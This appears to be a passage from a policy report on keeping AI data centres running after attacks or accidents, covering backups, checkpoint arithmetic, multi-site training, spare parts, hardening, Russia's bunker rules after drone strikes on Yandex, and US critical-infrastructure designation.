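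Restarting is worth practising separately. After the 2025 outage, Yandex's engineers explained that when several systems fail at once, "you can't just turn everything back on", because that could make things worse.

Drills cover only some of the possible failures. With six sites, there are six ways to lose one, 15 ways to lose two and 20 ways to lose three. A company that tested one of these 41 combinations a month would need almost three and a half years, and its systems would have changed long before it finished. A sensible company would test combinations in which the remaining sites have the least spare capacity or share a supplier.

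After its 2025 outage, Yandex promised to practise double failures. It may have meant two faults at one site, such as a lost substation and a failed restart, which are much easier to arrange than the closure of two sites that customers are using.

A planned drill is also easier to handle than an emergency. Staff know the date, can move work before they cut the power, and can call the drill off. The site comes back undamaged within hours, so the drill does not show what happens when the other sites run at full load for a month. Drills held at quiet times do not test the evening peak.

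Small tests can miss problems that appear only at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup Inc., 2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster that its storage system slowed down when 60 machines worked together, though tests with two to four machines had shown no problem. Five organisations had to compare their monitoring data to find the cause. Restoring one rack from a backup is therefore weak evidence that a company can restore a whole data hall.

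Customers also have to test their own backup arrangements, because a cloud company's drill does not show whether a customer's application will start elsewhere. Puzyrevskiy writes that Yandex was the first company in Russia to offer customers tools for such drills.

### Copies of a model

The minimum protection for an AI model is a copy at another site. The copy must include the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the company can answer users' requests. If the company also wants to resume training exactly where it stopped, it needs a checkpoint, which also records the recent history of each weight's adjustments.

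Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, a copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can send in 11 minutes. A finished model's weights don't change, so a copy stays up to date until the company releases a new version. Each extra copy also has to be guarded against theft.

A checkpoint is larger and soon goes out of date. At 14 bytes per weight, a plausible figure for training, each checkpoint of a model that size would be 5.7 terabytes. Sending one over the same link would take 76 minutes, so the company could not copy every half-hourly checkpoint to another site. If it sent one every 90 minutes, the newest complete copy would be about two hours old on average when disaster struck. A link ten times as fast would send each checkpoint in less than eight minutes.

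Companies cannot assume that their cloud provider makes these copies. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that Yandex automatically kept cloud storage files in four availability zones but left customers to back up their rented virtual machines.

The law may also require banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep data in their own country, which can prevent them from using backups abroad. TeleGeography suggests that governments may have to amend such rules to allow foreign backups. Until then, these organisations need a second site in the same country, ideally one that would not be hit by the same regional disaster.

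### How much work a sudden stop destroys

A sudden stop loses all the work done since the last checkpoint. If the stop is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3 would lose an average of 15 minutes each, or 4,096 GPU-hours in total. The cluster that Lablup studied saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours and lost an average of 0.98 hours per stop, close to the expected 1.1.

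Ordinary breakdowns already give companies a strong reason to save training progress often. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a typical GPU runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or around ten years, but a cluster of tens of thousands will probably have a breakdown every three hours. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. With saves every 30 minutes, that many interruptions would waste 1.7 million GPU-hours, which Bhardwaj and colleagues value at $15 million.

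Saving too often is wasteful too, because training slows down or pauses while the system copies the model. If each save pauses training for S minutes, the average time between stops is M minutes and the company saves every T minutes, the share of time it loses is approximately:

S ÷ T + T ÷ (2M)

The loss is smallest when T, the interval between checkpoints, is the square root of 2SM, where S is the time each save takes and M is the average time between interruptions. Meta's interruptions came about 186 minutes apart. If each save took one minute, the best interval would be about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work would each take about 5 per cent of the time. An attack every few years would hardly change M, so a company can keep the interval it set for ordinary breakdowns, but it needs to store some checkpoints elsewhere.

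Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a way to save the model after every training step without pausing training. A separate group of ordinary processors receives the same updates as the GPUs and keeps its own copy of the model. They tested this on 12 training machines and estimate that for Llama 3 it would cut the waste to 4,367 GPU-hours, from over 300,000 with conventional saves at the best interval. The processors would have to be at another site to survive the loss of the building, and the connection between the sites would then have to carry all the updates.

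Restarting a job may take longer than redoing the lost work. *FFTrainer* notes that reconnecting 2,048 GPUs alone can take 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes. At the cluster Lablup studied, the median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand. Only four of 12 series of automatic retries there succeeded, so a restart may well fail even when most of the equipment is intact.

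### Sending users' requests elsewhere

A company that serves a finished model from several sites can send new requests to the remaining sites when one fails. Monitoring software detects that the site has stopped responding, the system that distributes requests stops sending them there, and the other sites take over its share. Users may have to repeat a question that the failed site was answering.

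The other sites need the weights already loaded and enough free GPUs, so the arithmetic for six sites applies here. If too few GPUs remain, the company can limit each user's requests, switch some users to a smaller model or serve hospitals and other essential customers first. These choices are easier to make before an emergency.

An AI company can also pause training jobs and use their chips to answer requests. The jobs resume later from a checkpoint, so the company delays future models rather than disrupting service for current users. This works only if the training chips are compatible with the serving software and have good connections to the public internet.

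### Training at several sites

Training is harder to move because the chips exchange results after every step. Bhardwaj and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 imply that a step takes about four to seven seconds. A full set of updates for the model is about as large as its weights, so sending one over a 10-gigabit link would take 11 minutes. This is why *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) calls such exchanges between regions prohibitively expensive.

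A very rich company can build faster links, as Microsoft has done between its AI sites, but that does not make them practical for everyone else. *GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 chips at three data centres, considers dedicated high-capacity networks impractical.

Training across two sites can be less reliable than training at one. Suppose each site is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and the sites fail independently. A job that needs both sites stops 1.99 per cent of the time, while a job that can continue at either site stops completely only 0.01 per cent of the time.

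A method called DiLoCo lets each site train alone for a number of steps. Every site has a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. After those steps, it sends the other sites the overall change in its weights. The sites combine the changes and continue training from the result. In the original version, however, all the sites had to wait for the slowest before combining their changes.

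Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to train a model without waiting for every group of chips to report. A central coordinator combines whatever changes to the model have arrived, even if they come from only one group, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group fails, the others continue. When the failed group returns, it receives the current model from another group and rejoins. The groups exchange one twenty-fourth of the model at a time, which spreads out the network traffic.

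| Test | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Network capacity needed for eight data centres (simulated) | 198 gigabits a second | 0.84 gigabits a second |
| Time spent on useful work with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures (simulated) | 58% | 88% |
| Average score on text tests after training with those failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |

The 58 per cent figure is for a conventional system that can drop failed chips and continue with the rest. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the method with a system that cannot do this and achieves only 27 per cent. The 58 per cent figure is a fairer comparison with current practice.

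Google has also used the method outside a simulation. Douillard reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Another variant, DiLoCoX, trained a model with 107 billion weights over 1-gigabit links 357 times faster than the standard method, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Both comparisons are with conventional training over slow links, so they do not show that distant sites train faster than one site with the same chips.

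*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found the same quality as conventional training in models with up to 9 billion weights, and the match improved with scale. The 2025 review *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also reports that DiLoCo-style methods work better as models grow and tolerate participants that drop in and out. Still, a model with 107 billion weights is about a quarter of the size of Llama 3 405B, and public tests do not yet show that a company could train its largest model this way.

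The simulated failures are also milder than an attack. They hit chips at random, and most of the chips return after a delay. Google did test the loss of whole groups, but a fire could disable a group for months. The coordinator runs on ordinary processors and is split into several parts, which protects it against breakdowns, but the same fire could destroy the coordinator if all the parts were in one building.

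If a training job were split equally across eight sites, losing one would leave seven-eighths of the capacity, and the rest of the training would take about 14 per cent longer. A job running at only one site would stop if that site were lost.

Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across sites. The model produces many answers and learns from those that score well, and different sites can produce the answers. *AuroraRL* (2026) tested this with a trainer in the United States and four groups of chips in one to four other countries. When the trainer sent out the full weights after each update, output fell from 7,137 to 1,219 tokens (pieces of text) a second as the sites got further apart. When it sent only the weights that had changed, output fell by 13.7 per cent between one site and four. But the trainer was in one place, and learning would stop if it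 failed.

Training at several sites also creates more connections to protect. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) summarises draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which warns that attackers could intercept traffic between the sites. A company that spreads its training across sites so that it can survive a fire at one of them may therefore need better encryption and network security.

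### Months without a comparable cluster

Losing a building full of chips sets a company back far more than losing the work done since the last checkpoint. If replacing the chips takes six months and checkpoints are saved every 15 minutes, the wait for chips is about 17,500 times as long as the interval between checkpoints. Even with a perfect backup, the company can't resume until it has enough chips.

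Suppose a training run should take 100 days and the cluster stops on day 50. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the delay depends on how many replacement chips the company can find.

| Chips available after the stop | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|
| As many as before, at once | A few hours at most |
| Half as many | 50 days |
| A quarter as many | 150 days |
| None for six months, then as many as before | About 180 days |

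A backup cluster half the size of the original is very useful, but one a quarter of the size is only slightly better than waiting for the original to come back online, and the company would have to take its chips from other work. A much smaller cluster may not have enough memory to hold the model and its training data.

Buying or renting chips after an attack can be slow and expensive. The Insider reports that Russian market participants expected prices for servers and cloud services to rise after the strikes on Yandex, because computing capacity was short and data centres needed more protection. A company that arranges access to another cluster in advance is more likely to get it at a reasonable price, although the cluster's owner may need it in the same emergency.

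An owner whose chips survive an attack still needs somewhere to run them, and can recover much sooner if it has a suitable building ready than if it has to build one. On 26 October 2026 Yandex announced that the attacks had not damaged its supercomputers, two of which were at the first site that Ukraine hit, and that it had moved them to other sites, according to a report by the Russian state media outlet RT, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак БПЛА и вывезены в другие места* (2026). If so, Yandex avoided the hardest part of recovery, replacing the chips.

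### The cost of spare chips

A second cluster is the most reliable protection, but few companies will buy one and leave it idle. At Epoch AI's typical prices, the computing hardware for a 100-megawatt site costs $3 billion. A company with six such sites would need $3 billion of spare hardware to survive the loss of one, and $9 billion to survive the loss of three. Spread over a five-year life, the extra $6 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year. If the extra hardware would save the company $12 billion when three sites were lost, it would be worth buying only if the chance of that loss was more than 10 per cent a year.

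Until it is needed, the reserve can run experiments or other jobs that the company is willing to interrupt. Google tested a version of this by adding chips to a training run when they were free and removing them when they were not. With up to four times the usual number of chips at times, the Decoupled DiLoCo method trained a small model in 62 per cent of the normal time, compared with 80 per cent for conventional training. A company that used its reserve this way would train faster in normal times and lose the extra speed when a site failed.

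## Protecting a site and repairing it faster

Spare chips at a second site don't protect the people and equipment at the first. Owners can protect these by hardening the site, which means changing it so that damage is less likely or less severe. They can also prepare for repairs, which shortens an outage whatever caused it. A site may never need its fence to stop an attacker, but equipment breaks down at every data centre, so spare parts and a good repair plan will probably be useful eventually.

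### What each defence is for

| Defence | Purpose | Ordinary problems it also helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and barriers | Keep people and vehicles away from equipment and slow down intruders | Traffic accidents, theft |
| Protective enclosures | Shield equipment from debris and impacts | Storms |
| Detection | Warn staff early | Fires, leaks |
| Trained response | Stop an attack, help the injured and limit the damage | Medical emergencies, fires |
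| Separation of redundant equipment | Keep the spare working when the main unit fails | Fires, floods |
| Fire compartments | Confine a fire to the room where it starts | Accidental fires |
| Control of staff and suppliers | Prevent harm by people who have permission to enter, and by faulty or altered parts | Mistakes during maintenance |

Barriers, detection and response depend on each other. If guards take six minutes to arrive after an alarm, the barriers between the point of detection and the equipment must delay an intruder for longer than six minutes. An owner who cannot get guards there sooner can detect intruders further out or strengthen the barriers.

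Fire walls also have to hold until firefighters can start work. In Strasbourg, firefighters arrived 24 minutes after the alarm, then had to wait for the electricity to go off. If a fire reaches a wall rated for 60 minutes when the alarm sounds, and firefighters take as long to arrive, the wall has 36 minutes left. A 120-minute wall, which OVHcloud later promised for many of its buildings, has 96. NFPA 75, an American fire standard for computer equipment, requires at least an hour's resistance between computer rooms and the rest of the building. Walls alone may not keep out soot, which slowed the recovery in Strasbourg, or water from fire hoses, which damaged equipment in the Gulf. Separate ventilation and drainage for each compartment can reduce both problems.

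Owners can reduce the risk from insiders by checking people's backgrounds, admitting them only to the areas they need, and supervising dangerous work. Supervision may also prevent accidents like the CME outage, which began with a mistake during maintenance, and the Daejeon fire, which began while workers were moving batteries.

American Security Project writes that insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders, but its source is a report on data breaches, and the ratio may be quite different for physical damage. American Security Project also warns that a small number of vendors supply much of the equipment that runs data centre buildings, and that people outside those companies can see little of their supply chains. IAPS wants governments to find out which important components come from China and to encourage production elsewhere. That could make tampering harder and would help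 with repairs if China ever held back spare parts.

### Standards and evidence

ISO/IEC 22237, an international standard for data centre buildings, has four protection classes for the areas inside a site. Visitors may enter areas in the lowest class, but only named staff who need to be there may enter areas in the highest. This lets an owner spend the most on protecting the most important rooms.

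No security standard deals specifically with AI data centres, according to IAPS, which recommends developing one in phases. The first version would set out current best practice, and later ones would aim to protect against the most capable states. Owners could use a standard to show insurers, investors and customers how secure their sites are. In its AI plan of July 2025, the US government called for high-security data centre standards for military and intelligence work, but American Security Project found in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced them.

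A standard records what experts agree on, but it doesn't prove that the measures it recommends work. The evidence is best for fire resistance, because laboratories can burn a sample wall and time how long it lasts. They can also test doors and fences. Showing that guards, cameras and fences together prevent attacks on working data centres is much harder, because companies rarely disclose intrusions, and a site with no intrusions may have good defences or may never have interested an attacker.

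Attack statistics are unlikely to show soon whether a defence works. Suppose that an unprotected site has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious attack each year and that a new defence halves it. If 500 sites had the defence and 500 did not, the expected number of attacks over ten years would be 2.5 in the first group and 5 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. For now, owners can learn more by having a red team test their sites than by studying the industry's attack record.

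### How a spare shortens an outage

The time it takes to reopen a damaged site depends on which jobs have to wait for others. In a simple case:

Recovery time = inspection + the longer of building repairs and the wait for parts + installation and testing

Replacements for large electrical equipment can take years to arrive. In 2025 the International Energy Agency reported waits of up to four years for large power transformers and two to three years for cables, almost twice as long as in 2021. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Repairs compete with new data centres for this equipment. According to the American Security Project, about 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 had stalled in May 2026, and a power shortage was the main constraint on construction.

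The wait for replacement computers is usually shorter, but it can still be the main delay, as the estimate of up to six months for Yandex's equipment suggests.

The table below assumes that one part is damaged and the site cannot run without it. It also assumes that inspection takes one week, building repairs take six, and installation and testing take three. The last column uses the earlier figure of $400 million a year for a $2 billion site, or about $7.7 million a week.

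| Source of the replacement | Wait for the part | Recovery time | Value of idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order at the 2025 average | 128 weeks | 132 weeks | About $1 billion |
| Place reserved in a factory's schedule | 26 weeks | 30 weeks | $230 million |
| Reserve shared with other owners | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | $77 million |
| Owner's own spare | None | 10 weeks | $77 million |

The private spare saves no time here over the shared one, because the building is not ready for either until the seventh week. If the building were undamaged, the private spare would save four weeks. An owner should estimate how long the other repairs would take before paying to keep a spare on site. A spare in the same building may also burn with the original.

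The first row is probably too pessimistic. An owner facing two and a half years of closure would try to rent equipment, buy it second-hand, persuade another customer to give up a delivery or repair the damaged unit. Repairs to the Metcalf substation took 27 days after the attack there. However, owners cannot count on finding a suitable replacement in an emergency, especially if the damaged part has an unusual design.

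### Standard parts and shared reserves

An owner that uses the same design at six sites can keep one spare that fits them all instead of six different ones. But a hidden flaw in a standard part may affect every site, which is called a common-cause failure. A compromise is to use two or three designs and keep a spare for each.

Companies can also share spares. Suppose ten sites share one spare, and each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of needing it in a given year. At least one site will need it in about 10 per cent of years, but two or more will need it in only 0.4 per cent. Each owner gets most of the benefit of having its own spare for a tenth of the price.

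That calculation works for breakdowns but not for a campaign of attacks. *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* (Heins, 2026) reports that between 8 and 18 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres, one belonging to the social media company VK and one that the bank Sberbank was building. A reserve with one spare of each kind could have run out after the first or second strike. Members of a shared reserve need to decide in advance who has priority, and whether to keep more spares than breakdowns alone would justify.

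The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for American electricity companies, set up a programme in 2006 whose members must be ready to sell spare transformers to a member that loses equipment in a terrorist attack. The US Department of Homeland Security has also tested transformers designed for emergencies. In 2012 it and its partners moved three from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. The equipment, route and crew were ready beforehand, so the test is evidence that preparation helps, but it does not show how long an owner who starts with nothing would take.

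### Contracts and rehearsals

Compensation for late delivery doesn't bring a part any sooner, so for critical equipment an owner may do better to pay for a delivery date, a place in the factory's schedule or stock in the supplier's warehouse. The owner should also ask how many other customers have a claim on the same stock. The supplier's engineers can be as scarce as its parts, so the supply contract needs to cover them too.

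A repair plan should include an up-to-date list of equipment and software, which the South Korean government apparently lacked after the Daejeon fire. The plan should also settle who can declare the building safe and allow the power back on. Amazon had to wait for that permission after the first strike in the Gulf.

Talking through the plan will expose some problems, such as a missing phone number or two managers who each think the other is in charge. A practical exercise is better for checking whether the spare fits through the door. Staff should also test stored equipment regularly, because a part may not work after ten years in a warehouse.

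Repair crews can also practise specialised work. Cleaning one sooty rack in Strasbourg took seven hours. At that rate, one team working around the clock would need about 29 days to clean 100 racks, and ten teams would need about three. An owner who has already chosen a cleaning firm and agreed on its methods can start sooner than one who still has to get quotes.

### Russia's rules for camouflage and bunkers

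Some Russian operators had begun to reinforce their sites before the strikes on Yandex. In early September, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* that the industry expected to spend more on physical protection. Nikita Tsaplin, head of the hosting company RUVDS, predicted that capital spending would rise significantly and eventually make computing more expensive for customers.

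In late October, Russia's Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centres from drones. They cover sites that are running, under construction or in design, whoever owns them, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) and Heins describe the ministry's three categories of critical data centres.

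| Category | Likely effect of serious damage |
|---|---|
| K1 | Disruption of government functions for at least an hour |
| K2 | Disruption of regionally, economically or socially important systems, with outages of four hours or more |
| K3 | Harm mainly to the company that uses the site |

The categories depend on who would be hurt if a site closed, not on what the site cost. An expensive AI training site would be in K3 if its closure hurt only its owner, while a modest building that handled a region's payments could be in K2.

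For existing sites, the ministry recommends camouflage and several layers of defence, including reinforced structures, electronic warfare and anti-drone systems, though the law may limit who can use the last two. It recommends building new strategic sites underground or in bunkers. It also wants protective structures to keep the power and cooling working as well as the servers, because the servers can't run without either. Finally, it proposes a coordination centre to link operators with the emergency services, police and armed forces. The centre might be one of the cheaper measures, and it could shorten disputes about when repairs may begin.

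According to The Insider, people in the industry told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the measures were generally effective, but cited no trials. Some operators had already put up nets. But a document leaked from the Russian oil company Rosneft earlier in the year acknowledged that many such defences could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris, Antoniuk reports. Both views can be right if the defences reduce the average damage but sometimes fail. An owner who has installed them still needs backups and a repair plan.

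The Insider reports that the measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 per cent. A customer who pays $1 million a year for cloud services would pay up to $100,000 more. Some customers might prefer to spend that money on a copy of their data in another region.

### Doubts about going underground

Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, seemed ready to follow the ministry's advice. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) cites company sources who told the newspaper *Vedomosti* on 2 November about plans for underground data centres. One source said Rostelecom was discussing a joint site with the mining company Nornickel, which knows how to build and work safely underground. The sources expected underground sites to withstand drones and some missiles.

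A month later Rostelecom's head, Mikhail Oseevsky, sounded more cautious. On 1 December *Vedomosti* reported that the company was not building data centres underground and that Oseevsky considered it a difficult task. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier report, because Rostelecom could have been discussing a project it had not started. According to the business news agency Prime, Oseevsky told the news agency RIA Novosti that underground sites would not appear instantly and that companies were trying to use facilities left over from the Soviet Union. He recommended underground sites for state secrets and other extremely sensitive government information, which he distinguished from ordinary business data.

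Rich Miller, a journalist who covers the industry, had raised similar doubts in May, after the strikes on Amazon. In *Drone Strikes Bring New Focus on Hardened Facilities for Mission-Critical Infrastructure*, Miller (2026) calls data bunkers expensive and unsuitable for some customers and places. Most of these bunkers are in existing caves, mines or military shelters. Heins reports that the governor of Russia's Kemerovo region similarly proposed in October to put data centres in exhausted open-pit mines and quarries. Reusing a mine saves digging, but the owner has to accept its location, which may be far from a strong electricity supply or fast network links.

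Bunkers are much more practical for backup copies than for AI computing. The 810-gigabyte copy of Llama 3 405B would fit on a single storage drive, but the 16,384 chips that trained it need a large hall, tens of megawatts of electricity and a way to remove the same amount of heat. A company could therefore store its most valuable data underground fairly cheaply and still have nowhere to run its models after an attack.

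Rostelecom's approach gives bunkers a limited role. A source at the company described three levels of protection to *Vedomosti*: first a backup site with copies of the data, then computing spread over several distant sites, and only then an underground site. Rostelecom combines these to suit each client's needs, location and budget, according to *Kommersant*. This order fits what happened in October, when copies elsewhere saved most of the data at Yandex while its damaged buildings were still closed.

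### Moving away from the danger

Distance from an enemy can protect a site too, but moving an industry takes years. Heins reports that Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimated that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres were in and around Moscow. That would be about 145 of the 181 data centres Russia had in February 2026. Antoniuk notes that some companies considered moving data east of the Ural Mountains as early as 2023. Yandex's damaged sites were outside the Moscow region, so a few hundred kilometres from the capital was not far enough to protect them.

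*Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by mid-November the strikes had pushed Russian cloud servers to 90 per cent of their capacity, and companies were looking for space in Kazakhstan. The spare capacity could take over only about a ninth of the work already running. New capacity abroad might therefore do more to prevent the next long outage than nets over the old buildings. However, Prime reported that Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in November that he wanted data centres to go underground rather than abroad. A government may value control over its data more than a company does.

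Developers outside Russia have also reconsidered where to build. The American Security Project cites an April 2026 news report that a developer paused projects in the Middle East after war damage. Cloud companies seldom publish details of their physical security, so outsiders can see these changes in location more easily than improvements inside existing sites.

### How much protection is worth buying

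Suppose a successful attack would cost an owner $200 million, the earlier estimate for six idle months at a $2 billion site. If the chance of such an attack is 0.1 per cent a year, the expected loss is:

$200 million × 0.001 = $200,000 a year

A measure that halves the chance saves an average of $100,000 a year, so it is worth up to that much a year to the owner. Keeping one more guard on duty around the clock at $25 an hour costs $219,000 a year. On these assumptions, the extra guard would cost more than he saved even if he prevented every attack, but a cheap barrier that lasted 20 years might be well worth buying.

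The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected loss per year | Most that halving the chance is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $2 million | $1 million |

An owner whose site is near a war may reasonably use the bottom row or a higher figure. A company that a $200 million loss would bankrupt may also pay more than the average saving, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

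Faster repair is often better value. Cutting the outage from six months to two weeks would reduce the loss from $200 million to about $15 million. If the annual chance of attack is 0.1 per cent, that saves $185,000 a year on average, almost twice as much as halving the chance of attack. If accidents added a 0.4 per cent annual chance of the same outage, faster repair would save $925,000 a year. The extra guard would probably do little to prevent most of those accidents.

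Owners could also build several smaller sites instead of one large one. Todd Stein, an investor, argues in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (2026) that owners should add the possible cost of attacks and repairs to the cost of running a site. Large sites are cheaper to run, but he thinks several smaller ones could cost less over their lifetimes. If an owner replaces one site with four, each a quarter of the size and each with the same 0.1 per cent chance of attack, the expected loss is still $200,000 a year. It falls only if smaller sites attract fewer attacks, or if the surviving sites can take over some of the lost work. Even if it doesn't fall, the owner is much less likely to lose everything at once.

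### Losses that fall on the public

The example so far counts only the owner's loss. Suppose the attack that costs the owner $200 million also costs customers and the public $800 million. Halving a 0.1 per cent chance of attack is then worth $500,000 a year to society, but only $100,000 to the owner. A measure that did this for $300,000 a year would be worthwhile for society, yet the owner would lose $200,000 a year by paying for it alone.

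The $800 million has to be a real loss to society. When Yandex's taxi app stopped working, some passengers probably used a competitor, whose gain offset part of Yandex's loss, so adding up every company's lost sales would exaggerate the damage. Nobody gained when people could not get home or check their blood sugar. Such losses are some of the most serious harm, and counting only money would miss them.

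The American Security Project estimates that American AI infrastructure needs at least $500 billion more for computing and $2 billion more for physical and computer security by 2030. At that ratio, 0.4 per cent, a $2 billion site would spend $8 million on security, or $400,000 a year over 20 years. That is twice the owner's expected loss in the example, so the owner would refuse to pay. But if the spending halved the chance of an attack that would cost society $1 billion, it would save society $500,000 a year and be worth the money.

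Some protection only shifts attacks to other sites. If a stronger fence leads an attacker to choose the site next door, the first owner benefits but society may gain nothing. A government therefore has more reason to pay for measures that help many sites at once, such as police investigations and shared reserves of spare equipment, than for one company's fence.

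## Who must protect data centres

In the United States, owners, many of them large technology companies, set the physical security requirements for most data centres. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new requirements. Britain and Russia have gone further, in different ways.

Some American data centres must follow federal rules. According to the American Security Project, federal AI systems on a commercial cloud must meet the physical security requirements of a government programme called FedRAMP, and a 2023 law raised the standards for federal agencies' own data centres. Neither applies to a private site that does no government work, and no federal rule requires background checks on its staff. The 2023 law was about to lapse in June 2026 with no apparent replacement (Udinmwen, 2026, *US communities face uncertainties as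 federal data center law expires*).

The FBI can investigate threats and warn owners, but it does not set security standards for private sites. People in the industry told Bloomberg Government that the FBI had increased its contact with data centre operators, and that its Northern Virginia office spoke regularly with an industry group that shares information about threats. This contact is probably useful, since a tip to the FBI stopped Pendley's plot against Amazon.

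### Designation as critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government divides it into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the lead agency for nine.

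Data centres have no critical infrastructure sector of their own. They fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, as Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, explained in written testimony to a House subcommittee. CISA leads both sectors, but nobody there has a clear duty to look after data centres as such. American Security Project wants data centres to become the 17th sector, and argues that no federal agency is now responsible for analysing the risks to them. That is a slight overstatement, because CISA's two sectors already cover them in part.

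The subcommittee heard four witnesses on 29 April 2026, eight weeks after the first strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that three favoured some kind of separate status for data centres. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in data centres having their own coordinating council. Montgomery suggested a sector that combined them with cloud providers, and Samuel Visner, who chairs an information-sharing group for the space industry, agreed. Scott Algeier, who runs a similar group for information technology, took no position on a new sector but told the panel that data centres were already part of the discussions.

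Montgomery asked for less in writing than he suggested at the hearing. He asked Congress to make space systems the 17th sector, but asked only that CISA explain where data centres fit among the existing sectors.

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a broader proposal. Its report *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) calls on the president to designate the whole AI industry as a critical infrastructure sector, including models, chips, data centres and the services that deliver AI to users. The group uses four tests that CISA proposed in 2021: a sector must provide a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate, and coordination must bring real benefits.

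Not all AI data centres pass the second test. Montgomery told Congress that the Gulf strikes left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services. A site that only trains models could close for a month without any such effect, although a government that saw AI research as vital to national security might count the delay as debilitating. Designating particular services, or the sites that run them, would fit the definition better than designating every AI data centre.

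Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give data centre owners free help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists security software, threat intelligence, and support in responding to incidents and staying in operation. Designation would not automatically require anyone to build a stronger fence, so Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to let the government set minimum security standards.

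Two former homeland security officials told CyberScoop they expected at least the leading AI developers or their models to become critical infrastructure eventually. But Matt Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in AI policy. Bob Kolasky said the existing 16 sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned, so adding another might achieve little.

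CISA may also be too weak to take on more work. It has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and scaled back its help to operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). It was planning to study how data centres and other sectors depend on each other, but Algeier testified that the work stopped when a government shutdown put the team on leave. In October, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reported that the plan mentions AI only briefly. A week later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was missing from the White House's AI task force.

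For more than a year CISA also lacked a legally protected forum for discussing weaknesses with companies. The department closed the old one in March 2025 and opened a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. Hayden said the new forum lets CISA call meetings quickly and the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The government could therefore bring in the operators of the most important data centres without waiting for a 17th sector.

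Unnamed sources in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) also object to designation because they expect its main effect to be more surveillance of people who criticise AI. Readers cannot judge how much those sources know, but the worry is reasonable because the 2025 Philadelphia police bulletin had already listed lawful protest as a sign of risk. A rule that let companies and police share information only about specific threats would reduce this danger and still allow the tips that stop real plots.

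### Standards for computers and substations

The most relevant federal guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is still a draft. It covers the computing environment of AI data centres but leaves out almost everything that a physical attack would damage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the draft as SP 800-239 on 27 July and took comments until 25 September.

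According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft covers access to the computers, their management, the computation and data storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a related initiative. An owner could follow every recommendation and still have a site that is easy to disable. The draft is still relevant to recovery because it calls for checkpoints and software that can work around broken hardware.

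The guidance is voluntary for private companies. It may become mandatory for those that sell to the government, since federal contracts already require compliance with some earlier NIST publications.

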